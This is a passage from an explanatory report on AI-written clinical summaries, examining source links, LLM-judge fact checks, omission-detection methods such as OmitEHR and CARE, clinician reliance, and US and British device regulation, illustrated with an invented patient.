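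Parambath and colleagues describe a tool in which clicking a summary sentence opens the source note beside it, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. They tested it with 46 medical students, residents and senior physicians in video sessions of about 30 minutes between November 2023 and January 2024. Participants reviewed summaries of invented charts and could check as many statements as they liked. Participants gave the tool an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Many liked being able to check only the statements that seemed important or surprising.

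All three authors own shares in Abstractive Health, which developed the tool, and two of them co-founded the company. They did not measure how long a check took, whether participants checked correctly, or whether participants noticed errors. The study is good evidence that clinicians like this kind of link, but not that it helps them catch mistakes.

A highlighted sentence can also draw attention away from the text around it. In Mrs. Pask's 2024 emergency note, the tool might highlight the sentence confirming that she started daily aspirin but not the next one, which explains that she was to take it only until a neurologist could settle the diagnosis. The tool highlights one sentence even if the summary combines information from several.

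### Links that only partly support a statement

Zhang and colleagues gave the models 222 invented clinical questions that four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes could answer. They counted how many statements came with an accurate quotation, and an LLM judge then decided whether the quotations fully supported them. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Statements with an accurate quotation | Statements fully supported by their quotations | Supported after a further search of the source |
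|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately almost every time, but its quotations usually covered only part of each statement. One answer advised low-dose aspirin for a pregnant patient from 12 weeks' gestation, but the quotation did not mention 12 weeks. A reader who opened the link would see the right drug and dose, and might not notice that the timing was missing.

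Most of the unsupported details were probably not hallucinations, because the models had often quoted too little of their source. When the LLM judge searched the guideline sections that the model had read, it found full support for many more statements (last column). Instructing the models to support every point helped most of them, but a gap remained. Chart summaries could do worse, because charts are messier than guidelines and the researchers had designed the questions so that the guidelines contained the answers.

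Even a link that fully supports a statement can mislead, because it can reassure a doctor who needs to open a different document. "History of TIA" in Mrs. Pask's summary could link to the resident's admission note, which contains the words "TIA 2024," but the doubt about the TIA is in the older note that the resident copied from. "Biopsy results pending" could link to the discharge note, which shows only that the results were pending on the day she went home.

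### How Duke's Scout works

Duke designed its chart tool, Scout, around source links. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, describe how it produces an answer:

1. The user types a task, such as a request for a summary or a list of items to fill in. An LLM plans which parts of the record to search.
2. Other LLM processes search the notes, laboratory results, medications and other data. They keep the identification number of every item they use.
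3. Scout writes the answer from this material and turns the numbers into citations.
4. Clicking on a citation opens an "evidence card" with the relevant passage or data point.

Scout therefore bases its links on material it retrieved, rather than on a search for similar text afterward. When the researchers checked 187 statements from answers about five patients, they still found six without adequate support. Two were true but lacked a proper citation. The main problems with the others were outdated information that newer notes contradicted and symptoms listed in the wrong category.

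### The crossover trial

To test Scout, seven senior physicians from different specialties each wrote a realistic task, such as preparing a cancer patient's case for a meeting of specialists, and chose ten charts for it. Twenty participants, including physicians, nurses and transplant coordinators, did the tasks, for a total of 200 cases. Each participant used Scout for five patients and the record system alone for the other five, and the researchers randomized which came first.

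| Average result | Record system alone | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | 9.67 minutes | 6.03 minutes |
| Accuracy, 0 to 10 | 8.08 | 8.28 |
| Completeness, 0 to 10 | 7.39 | 8.23 |
| Relevance, 0 to 10 | 8.50 | 8.55 |
| Perceived workload, 0 to 100, lower is better | 32.8 | 24.1 |

Participants finished 37.6% faster with Scout. The researchers could rule out a drop of half a point on all three quality scores, which was the standard they had set in advance for considering Scout's answers no worse. The gain in completeness was statistically significant.

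The physician who wrote each task also scored the answers, and knowing the charts made them more likely to notice an omission. The evaluators weren't told which answers came from Scout, and the researchers put all the answers into the same format. But Scout's phrasing may sometimes have revealed which answers were its own. Each task also had only one evaluator, so its scores depended on one person's idea of a good answer.

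The tasks also made omissions unusually easy to see. Participants filled in templates with items such as the date a patient started dialysis, so a missing item left a blank. An ordinary summary has no blanks to show what is missing. In Scout's early use outside the trial, more than half of the requests were for broad summaries or chart reviews.

Participants timed themselves and stopped when they felt comfortable submitting the answer. The 6.03 minutes includes typing the request, waiting, and any checking they chose to do, but Gao and colleagues don't report how many evidence cards participants opened. Participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may be more confident in information they find themselves than in an AI's answer they review.

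### The 2026 rollout and two defects

*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks with Scout between September 2025 and early August 2026. Most of them joined after July 9, 2026, when Duke opened Scout across the health system to physicians and other eligible clinicians who completed a training course of about 11 minutes. The median response took about 40 seconds, and one in ten took more than two and a half minutes.

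Duke found two defects in Scout before the wider launch. In May 2026, testers found that a search process could fail partway through a task and leave Scout with no evidence when it wrote the answer. Scout checked for evidence only once, before that point, so it could in principle have produced the unsupported answers it was designed to prevent. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer and added two tests that run before every update.

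In April, clinicians evaluating a discharge summary task noticed the other defect, which was harder to see. The model sometimes misread descriptions of doses and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke now instructs Scout to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses. No affected text entered a patient's chart.

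A source link might not have exposed that error. Suppose a note tells Mrs. Pask to take 80 mg of pantoprazole a day for eight weeks and then 40 mg a day. If a tool added the two doses and reported 120 mg a day, the link would open a passage containing both numbers, but the reader would still have to realize that they shouldn't be added.

### When checking saves time

Checking a summary through its links is faster than reading the chart only if:

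**Time to read the summary + (statements checked × time per check) < time to read the chart**

Suppose Mrs. Pask's doctor needs one minute to read a summary and would need ten minutes to read the relevant part of her chart. All of these values are invented:

| Where the link leads | Time per check | Statements checked | Total, including reading the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence | 30 seconds | 12 | 7 minutes |
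| The whole note | 90 seconds | 12 | 19 minutes |
| The whole note | 90 seconds | 4 | 7 minutes |

With links to sentences, checking saves time as long as the doctor checks fewer than 18 statements. With links to whole notes, the limit is six. Time spent typing a request and waiting for the answer lowers both limits.

The limits are much lower if the doctor would otherwise have skimmed the chart for three minutes, which is closer to normal practice. Then there is time for fewer than four checks, even with links to sentences. The doctor would do best to use them on statements that could change Mrs. Pask's treatment, such as her allergy, the TIA and the biopsy results.

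Scout's users probably had to choose which statements to check, too. The answers about five patients contained 187 statements, or about 37 per answer. A participant who checked them all in the 9.67 minutes the task took without Scout would have had less than 16 seconds for each, even if asking, waiting and reading took no time. One passage may support several statements, which would make checking faster, but participants finished in about six minutes, so they very likely left many statements unchecked.

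### Why links cannot reveal omissions

A link has to start from a statement, so if the summary omits Mrs. Pask's throat swelling, it has no link to the 2011 letter. Her doctor could check every statement, find them all correct, and still not know how dangerous amoxicillin would be for her.

A doctor who spends ten minutes reading the chart may therefore come across the letter by chance, while one who spends ten minutes checking links sees only documents that the tool has already selected. A doctor who opens a whole note may notice an omitted fact near the cited one, which is a reason to show more than a single sentence.

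The tool's search settings matter more for omissions. Duke replaced Scout's option to search a patient's entire history with a two-year window, to limit costs and encourage users to choose dates deliberately. That window would exclude Mrs. Pask's 2011 letter, though users can still enter earlier dates by hand.

Scout's higher completeness score is encouraging because it suggests that a good search can find facts that a person working alone misses. But the higher score probably came from the search rather than the links.

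### Whether clinicians open the links

A brief search found no published logs of how often clinicians open the links in chart summaries, and no study of whether these links make clinicians trust a summary more without checking it more. Hospitals could collect such logs fairly easily. Shah and colleagues already track how often Stanford's staff open automated summaries.

The closest evidence on trust comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each question, the physicians saw an AI's answer with passages from medical literature, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

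The citations were less helpful when the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the cited passages supported the AI's answer kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Those who thought at least one passage supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23 (34.8%).

The study required these physicians to rate every passage, so they did check them. Some passages apparently still looked relevant enough to persuade them. But the numbers are small, and physicians may have been less sure of their own answers in the cases where they saw support for the AI's. The study also had no group without citations, so it can't show how much the citations increased reliance on the AI. A link to a chart may be easier to judge, since confirming a dose takes less interpretation than deciding whether a textbook passage supports a diagnosis.

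Chanda and colleagues also cite research in which even random citations raised non-experts' trust in AI answers. This increase seems to disappear when people check the citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), answers whose random citations had been checked by users got an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could be due to chance. People who checked citations also tended to trust the answers less, perhaps because they checked when they were already suspicious.

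If clinicians react in the same way, links that they rarely open could make a summary seem more reliable than it is. Counting clicks would not show whether this happens, because a doctor who knows the patient well may not need to check. A hospital could learn more by planting a few false statements with plausible links in training cases, then counting how many clinicians open the links and how many of those clinicians notice the errors.

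## Automated checks, and why missing facts escape them

A clinician with a few minutes can open only some of the links in a summary, but software can check every statement. Such checks are fairly good at finding statements that the record doesn't support. They are much worse at finding omissions, because a missing fact leaves no text to check. Methods that find some omissions start by working out which facts the summary should include, so they can only be as good as that selection.

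### Checking the statements that are there

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks a hospital-course summary against the patient's notes. Like Stanford's check of ChatEHR, it finds related passages in the notes and has an LLM judge compare them with the summary, but it first has an LLM split the summary into single claims. The judge marks each claim as supported, not supported or not addressed. According to one summary, a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock, a collapse in blood pressure caused by infection. The judge marked the claim that septic shock was the reason for the tube as not supported, because nurses had written that the tube was for a procedure and that it came out soon afterward.

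The judge marked 27 of the summary's 30 claims as supported, two as not supported, and one as not addressed. Catching the claim about the breathing tube was useful, because patients in septic shock often need one and a reader would have had little reason to doubt it.

To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients, with three clinicians on each statement. This took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label, which shows why hospitals want to automate the work. For LLM-written summaries, the best versions of VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of individual claims. Clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. The comparison favors the software somewhat, because a consensus varies less than any one clinician's opinion.

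Much of that agreement comes from easy cases. Most claims in an LLM's summary are supported, so even a judge that passed everything would agree with clinicians most of the time. For individual claims that at least one clinician had marked as not supported, agreement between clinicians was only 34%. This disagreement makes it hard to score software on the errors that matter most.

Splitting a summary into claims can also go wrong. One summary listed several tests together with everything they had ruled out, and the LLM produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had found no infection around the eyes. Models differed widely at this task on *FactEHR*, a dataset of 2,168 clinical notes. Gemini produced relevant and correct facts, while Llama-3 produced fewer and less consistent ones.

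Duke checks its chart tool, Scout, with a modified version of VeriFact. The LLM judge reported 51 errors in outputs for 70 tasks. When Gao and colleagues checked the outputs for five patients by hand, all 170 claims the judge had passed were correct, but the chart also supported 11 of the 17 claims the judge had flagged. In some cases the judge had missed evidence that Scout cited correctly, and in others it had flagged a harmless rewording.

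If the same proportion of the 51 reported errors were false alarms, only about 18 would be real, though five patients are too few for a reliable estimate. False alarms may also inflate Stanford's error counts for ChatEHR. A judge like this is still useful for screening, since someone who rechecked only the 17 flagged claims would have found all six real problems.

Like Stanford's check, VeriFact does not address omissions, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge.

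### A test with known omissions

To find out whether LLM judges can detect omissions, researchers need notes in which they know exactly what is missing. Clinicians' own notes can't serve as the standard because they omit facts too. Fox and colleagues therefore listed the facts in each consultation's transcript and added whatever the clinician's note lacked. They then copied the completed notes and introduced one error into each copy. Of the resulting 500 pairs, 298 had a copy that lacked a fact, and 202 had a copy with something added or altered.

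Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a check by other models. Fox and colleagues therefore also included pairs in which a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere in the note.

They tested eight designs for an LLM judge, covering every combination of three choices:

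- The judge checks only whether the transcript supports the note, or also whether the note leaves out anything important.
- It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10.
- It assesses each note once, or eight times with the results combined.

The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed copy below the complete one, with ties counting as half. If a judge scores the flawed copy lower in 40 of 100 pairs, the same in 40, and higher in 20, its paired discrimination is 0.60, compared with 0.50 expected from random guessing.

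| Judge | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Range across the eight designs | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.50 to 0.63 |
| Best of the eight on omissions | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| The judge that Composo uses in its own product | 0.89 | 0.52 |

Fox and colleagues work for Composo, so the last row counts against their own product.

These scores overstate how useful the judges would be, because a hospital never has a complete copy of the note for comparison. When the best design assessed notes one at a time, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two of the yes-or-no designs flagged about 41% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete ones.

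All the judges used models from one family and were not allowed to reason before answering. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, the gap in detection between added and missing content remained. However, one of the Gemini judges flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of the complete ones, so the choice of model also matters.

### Why rewording and voting did not help

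A wrong dose appears in the note, so a judge can compare it with the transcript. To find missing facts, the judge has to go through the whole transcript and notice what the note leaves out. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test of the same weakness outside medicine. AbsenceBench attributes the weakness to the way LLMs attend to relevant pieces of text, since a gap contains no text to attend to. Models did better when the researchers put a marker wherever they had removed something, but nobody can mark the gaps in a real note without already knowing what is missing.

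Changing the instructions mostly made the judge more or less likely to flag any note. When Fox and colleagues told it to check for completeness as well as accuracy, it flagged more notes with omissions, but also more notes without them. Assessing each note eight times made the results steadier, but combining them won't reveal that Mrs. Pask's allergy is missing if the judge overlooks the omission every time. Voting across the eight assessments raised paired discrimination on omissions by about 0.05 at most.

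Composo's judge had an instruction that "omissions are NOT errors." Deleting that line did not help, but adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6% without increasing false alarms. The judge still flagged 12.1% of complete notes. Fox and colleagues also had software rewrite the prompts and keep the versions that scored best, but the gains disappeared when they tested those versions on new consultations.

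Letting one judge model reason before answering raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, so current reasoning models would probably do better than the eight designs did. But reasoning also improved detection of added and altered content, so omissions were still harder to detect.

### Listing the facts first

Two methods worked better. Both replace the open question with a series of specific ones, such as "Does the note say that she takes ibuprofen?"

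The more elaborate method is a pipeline with four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. It found about 39 per consultation.
2. Another request removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the others as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks whether each fact is fully, partly or not at all in the note.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

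The other method checks the note in a single request. Its prompt, which came from the automatic rewriting, has the model list the facts, check each one, and then score the note out of 10. The software flags any note scored below 10. Under the original settings, this prompt had performed no better than the others, apparently because the model had no room to carry out the instructions.

| Result | Pipeline | Single request |
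|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Complete notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader gets | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation | A score |

When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a verdict on every fact. How the software combines the verdicts also matters. A note that lacks one of 38 facts still contains 97% of them, so an average hardly changes even when the missing fact is a drug allergy. With the same number of false alarms, the rule about critical facts caught 2.7 times as many omissions as averaging did.

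Fox and colleagues built their test by listing facts, which may favor methods that do the same. To partly address this concern, they gave a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which verdict came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten, but was also a coauthor of the study.

Both methods raised many more alarms on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran them on 261 notes from their audit of commercial scribes. The audit had found no errors in 174 of these, but the pipeline flagged 22.4% of those notes and the single request flagged 44.2%. Some of these alarms may be correct, because the audit was strict about what counted as an error. With a new threshold, the single request caught 32.2% of the notes with omissions and flagged 5.2% of the others. A hospital would therefore need to set the threshold using its own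 notes.

The pipeline is also poor at detecting invented content, since adding an invented sentence doesn't remove any facts from the summary. A hospital that used it would still need a separate check for hallucinations.

### Facts that survive under another heading

Neither method can detect when a fact is missing from its proper section but appears elsewhere in the note. Suppose a scribe leaves penicillin out of Mrs. Pask's allergy section, but the plan says to avoid amoxicillin because her throat once swelled. A model that checks whether the note mentions the allergy will correctly answer yes, but a nurse who looks only at the allergy section before giving an antibiotic won't see it.

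Of the 57 omissions of this kind in the test, the pipeline flagged none and the single request flagged four. In most of these notes, the fact still appeared under a different heading. These are the mildest omissions in the test, because a doctor who reads the whole note will usually find the fact. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, so that the task becomes finding a misplaced fact rather than a missing one.

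### OmitEHR

A consultation may contain about 40 important facts, few enough to check one by one. The notes from a hospital stay contain hundreds of sentences, most of which don't belong in the summary. Software therefore needs some measure of salience, meaning how important it is to include a fact, given the patient and the summary's purpose.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, MED-OMIT, that uses a simulated diagnosis to estimate how important missing facts are. It extracts facts from a conversation, finds those missing from the note, and weights each by how much it changes the list of possible diagnoses. This should work well for Mrs. Pask's ibuprofen, which helps explain her ulcer, but it could work badly for her penicillin allergy, which affects her treatment rather than her diagnosis.

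Lin and colleagues instead train a model on summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were in wide use. Their method, OmitEHR, estimates how likely a clinician would have been to include each sentence from the notes, and then checks whether the LLM's summary covers the likeliest ones:

**Omissions(B) = TopK(S) ∩ {s : cov(s, B) = 0}**

Here *S* is the set of sentences in the notes and *B* is the LLM's summary. TopK(*S*) is the *K* sentences with the highest estimated salience. The coverage of a sentence, cov(*s*, *B*), is 2 if the summary states the same fact, 1 if it makes a related statement but lacks some detail, and 0 if it contains nothing related. The symbol ∩ means that OmitEHR flags only sentences that are in the top *K* and also have a coverage of 0.

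Suppose the notes from Mrs. Pask's hospital stay contain five sentences, and an LLM writes this summary: "Bleeding gastric ulcer. Gastroenterology stopped her aspirin. Going home on pantoprazole." With *K* set to 3 and invented salience values, OmitEHR would work as follows:

| Sentence in the notes | Salience | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gastroenterology stopped aspirin. | 0.93 | 2 | No flag |
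| Ulcer biopsies sent, results pending. | 0.88 | 0 | Flag |
| Pantoprazole 40 mg twice a day. | 0.81 | 1 | No flag |
| Says her throat swelled after amoxicillin. | 0.35 | Not checked | No flag |
| Slept well. | 0.04 | Not checked | No flag |

The flag for the biopsies is correct and could keep a family doctor from overlooking the result. But OmitEHR doesn't flag two other omissions: the dose of pantoprazole, which counts as a missing detail with a coverage of 1, and the throat swelling, which ranks fourth. Raising *K* to 4 would catch the throat swelling, but raising it to 5 would add a pointless flag about her sleep.

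### How well OmitEHR works

The data came from 5,000 internal medicine admissions and contained 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini compared the notes with the clinician's summary and labelled 5.9% of sentences as directly included in the summary, 30.5% as indirectly related and 63.5% as unrelated. OmitEHR treats the first two groups as salient. The model learns from a sentence's wording and from features such as its section heading and how often it recurs in other notes.

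These labels are only moderately reliable. Two clinicians independently labelled 300 of the sentences. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.65 between the two clinicians' labels, and 0.45 and 0.41 between GPT-5-mini's labels and each clinician's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Given one salient and one unrelated sentence from the same stay, OmitEHR ranked the salient one higher about 83% of the time. An LLM that rated every sentence did so 81% of the time. However, this test used GPT-5-mini's labels, which OmitEHR also learned from. Against the clinicians' labels for the 300 sentences, the LLM scored 86% and OmitEHR 82%, a difference that could be due to chance.

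The better evidence comes from two clinicians who reviewed the flags. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote summaries of 25 hospital stays, and OmitEHR and the LLM method each flagged ten possible omissions per summary. The clinicians judged every flag without knowing which method it came from.

| Average per summary, out of ten proposals | OmitEHR | LLM rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.6 | 3.3 |
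| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.8 | 0.7 |

OmitEHR did better by either standard, though for half of its confirmed omissions, only one of the two clinicians agreed. Differently worded sentences can describe the same fact, so 5.6 sentences may represent fewer than 5.6 facts. The clinicians had not treated these patients, and they read an LLM's explanation of each sentence, which may have influenced them. Lin and colleagues included no decoys, such as facts that the summary already covered, so they can't tell how readily the clinicians would agree with any proposed omission.

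The review also can't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because nobody read the full notes to look for others. Lin and colleagues set *K* to 100, but an average stay had about 220 sentences that GPT-5-mini labelled as salient, and the top 100 contained about half of them. OmitEHR doesn't check whether the summary covers the rest, though many of those sentences probably repeat the same facts.

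Checking one summary takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13, depending on which model judges coverage. Having an LLM rate every sentence costs about six times as much. The labels for all 5,000 admissions cost $678, so a hospital could afford to train its own version.

### Whether past summaries are a good guide

OmitEHR treats the facts clinicians included in past summaries as the ones that matter. This is fairly reasonable because the model learns from thousands of summaries, so individual lapses have little effect. If one resident forgets to mention a pending biopsy but most others remember, the model will still learn that pending biopsies belong in a summary.

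Habits that doctors share can shape what OmitEHR learns to treat as important. If doctors at a hospital rarely record why a patient stopped taking a drug, OmitEHR will learn that such sentences are unimportant. The UCSF comparison found nearly one omission per hospital course in physicians' own summaries, so there are gaps for it to learn. Some are harmless in the original document. Doctors may leave an allergy out of the hospital course because the discharge document lists allergies in another section, but a model trained only on hospital courses has no information to distinguish this from leaving the allergy out because it was unimportant.

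The clinician review is a weak test of this assumption. Reviewers saw only the sentences that OmitEHR had ranked highly, so they could not notice important facts that it had learned to rank low. They were also hospital clinicians, who may share the habits of the doctors who wrote the summaries. A better test would be to ask family doctors which facts they had needed after a patient's hospital stay, and then look up how OmitEHR ranked them. If past doctors played down women's symptoms, OmitEHR may also rank those symptoms too low. A hospital could check for this by changing only the patient's gender in the notes, as Rickman did with care records, and seeing whether the rankings change.

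Retraining a detector on recent summaries could make it miss more omissions. As clinicians sign more summaries drafted by LLMs, more of the training data will contain the LLMs' omissions, and the detector would gradually stop flagging the facts that LLMs tend to leave out.

### The cost of missing fewer

OmitEHR limits how many sentences it checks, so it will miss some omissions. With *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a hospital instead chooses what share of omissions it will tolerate missing, and the software works out how many sentences it has to show the clinician.

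An LLM judge scores each source sentence for importance and for how well the summary covers it. CARE then uses a set of documents with known omissions to choose cutoffs for both scores. In the main tests, the cutoffs had to keep the average share of missed omissions at 15% or less, with 95% confidence. The guarantee holds only for documents similar to those in the set. The known omissions came from an LLM that compared each source with a human-written summary, so CARE's cutoffs partly reflect those summary writers' habits.

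CARE met the target in all five kinds of document tested, but it had to show clinicians much more of the source text when documents were long. It had to show 29% of the source sentences for recorded consultations, and 62% to 72% for hospital courses, discharge summaries and research articles. In the discharge records, this came to about 236 sentences per patient, so the clinician would have to read most of the record that the summary was supposed to condense. Even then, between 56% and 94% of the long documents had at least one omission that CARE did not show.

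### What flags do to the reader

Flags can help only if clinicians use them well, and there is little evidence on whether they do. In a small experiment with CARE, three clinicians did 75 reviews, some with flags and some without. Without flags, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, the clinicians and the software together found 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer, at about 11 minutes each.

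The clinicians didn't seem to rely on the flags instead of looking for themselves. Their own highlights covered 60.3% of the omissions when they had flags, more than when they didn't, though the difference could be due to chance. The flags may not have improved the summaries, because when software checked the edited versions, omissions had fallen by a similar amount with and without flags. The study also did not measure over-reliance, and a doctor with one minute may behave differently from one with 11 minutes.

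False alarms take up doctors' attention. On average, both of OmitEHR's reviewers rejected more than four of its ten proposals. A doctor who reads that many useless sentences in every summary may start to skip the rest.

A summary with no flags carries a different risk, because the reader may take it to be complete, much as clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment seem to have misread the hidden estimates. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 scribe notes have an important omission, about the share in Fox and colleagues' audit, and the two fact-listing methods perform as well as they did in the benchmark:

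| Out of 1,000 notes | Pipeline | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission, flagged | 37 | 55 |
| Complete notes, flagged | 23 | 53 |
| Notes with an omission, not flagged | 113 | 95 |
| Chance that an unflagged note has an omission | 12.0% | 10.7% |

The chance of an omission was 15% before any check, so a note that passes is only slightly safer than an unchecked one. If a green tick leads the doctor to read the note less carefully, the check could do more harm than good. A message such as "No critical omission found among 38 facts; this check misses most omissions" would be more accurate, though nobody has tested whether clinicians would heed it.

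Another option, suggested by Lin and colleagues, is to send the possible omissions back to the LLM so that it can revise the summary before a clinician sees it. The clinician would have fewer flags to deal with, but the summary would get longer, and a wrongly flagged fact would end up in the text.

Hospitals could also use these methods to monitor a tool over time. If an update doubled the scribe notes with omissions from 150 to 300 in every 1,000, the single request would flag about 154 notes instead of 108. A hospital that checked a few thousand notes a month would notice the increase, even though the method misses most omissions.

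## Regulation and responsibility for the signed note

In the United States and Great Britain, clinicians can generally use an AI tool that only summarizes without a regulator's prior approval. Regulators treat summarizing as clerical work as long as a clinician reviews the result. The clinician who signs the note and their hospital or practice are then mainly responsible for an error, even one they had little chance of noticing.

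### Clerical work or a medical device

In law, a medical device is a product that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. This includes software that looks for tumors in scans, but not software that books appointments. Makers have to meet safety rules, and an outside body has to certify riskier devices.

AI summaries are hard for regulators to classify because they don't diagnose patients but do affect which facts a doctor has in mind when making a diagnosis. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* describes AI scribes as "inference machines" because summarizing a consultation involves judging what is important enough to include.

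Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), takes a narrower view. Its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives the example of software that summarizes a meeting of clinical experts. Doctors may find the summary valuable when making decisions, but documenting a meeting is not in itself a medical purpose.

Suppose three products process Mrs. Pask's visit. One transcribes the conversation, one summarizes it, and one also suggests a diagnosis, "ulcer caused by *H. pylori* and ibuprofen." Simplified, the rules treat them as follows:

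| Product | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes | Generally not a device | Not a device | Generally not a device |
| Summarizes | Generally not a device if it makes no recommendation | Not a device if a clinician reviews the text and the maker claims no medical purpose | Depends on the maker's stated purpose |
| Suggests a diagnosis | Not a device if it meets four conditions | A device | A device, usually one that needs outside certification |

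### The exclusions in American law

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including software for administrative work such as billing, for healthy living, for displaying laboratory results, for keeping patient records, and for some kinds of decision support. The exclusion for records covers software that stores, transfers or displays the equivalent of a paper chart, but not software whose maker intends it to interpret or analyze records for diagnosis or treatment.

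A doctor who opens a paper chart has every page, so a summary is not obviously equivalent to one. The software's maker can still argue that the summary only documents care.

The exclusion for decision support has four conditions, and the software has to meet all of them. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), both by law firms, explain the law. In plain terms, the conditions are:

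1. The software doesn't process or analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, which can include a patient's own data.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to them.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

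The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a new interpretation of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* on January 6, 2026. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had accused the agency of adding requirements that the law doesn't contain.

The FDA will now ease enforcement of the device rules for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). A tool that blames Mrs. Pask's ulcer on *H. pylori* and ibuprofen could avoid those rules in the United States, but it would count as a device in Britain.

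The FDA's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote AI innovation. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, and that the agency took the unusual step of issuing it without asking for public comment.

### Whether doctors can review what a summary leaves out

Suppose a tool recommends giving Mrs. Pask a supervised test dose of amoxicillin. It cites her allergy list, which says "reaction unknown," and many people with such a vague record of penicillin allergy turn out not to be allergic. Her doctor opens the link, confirms the wording and agrees. But the tool did not search the scanned letter about her throat swelling.

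The doctor has reviewed all the information the software used to make the recommendation, but has not seen the fact that makes the recommendation dangerous. Whether this meets the legal condition depends on what counts as the "basis." If the basis is only the information the software used, a source link may be enough. If it also includes how the software selected that information, the tool would have to show which dates and types of document it searched, and that it could not read the scanned letters.

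The narrower reading seems more likely to prevail, because the condition concerns what the maker intends the software to enable, not how often doctors notice a problem. A maker is still free to disclose more. A line such as "12 scanned documents not searched" would take little space and could lead Mrs. Pask's doctor to the letter.

The condition is even less useful for an ordinary summary, because the law requires a reviewable basis only when the software makes a recommendation. A line such as "History of TIA. Not on aspirin" recommends nothing, but it could lead a doctor to restart the aspirin just as surely as an explicit suggestion, and the tool would not have to provide a basis for it.

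### The end of federal model cards

Separate American rules required disclosure about AI tools but not approval. From January 2025, makers of certified record software had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they offered, such as an alert for sepsis. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these "model cards" covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data and performance.

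ONC, the federal health technology office, is withdrawing the model card requirement, as it proposed in December 2025. Its final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 26, 2026, and removes 14 of the 60 criteria for certifying record software. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the rule as much more limited than the proposal, which would have removed 34. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on October 28, except for a few provisions that start on January 1, 2027.

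Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office had justified the proposal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit. That lack is plausible for doctors in the middle of a clinic, who are unlikely to read 31 items about a tool. But a hospital committee choosing a product has more time and can use the information on behalf of all the hospital's doctors.

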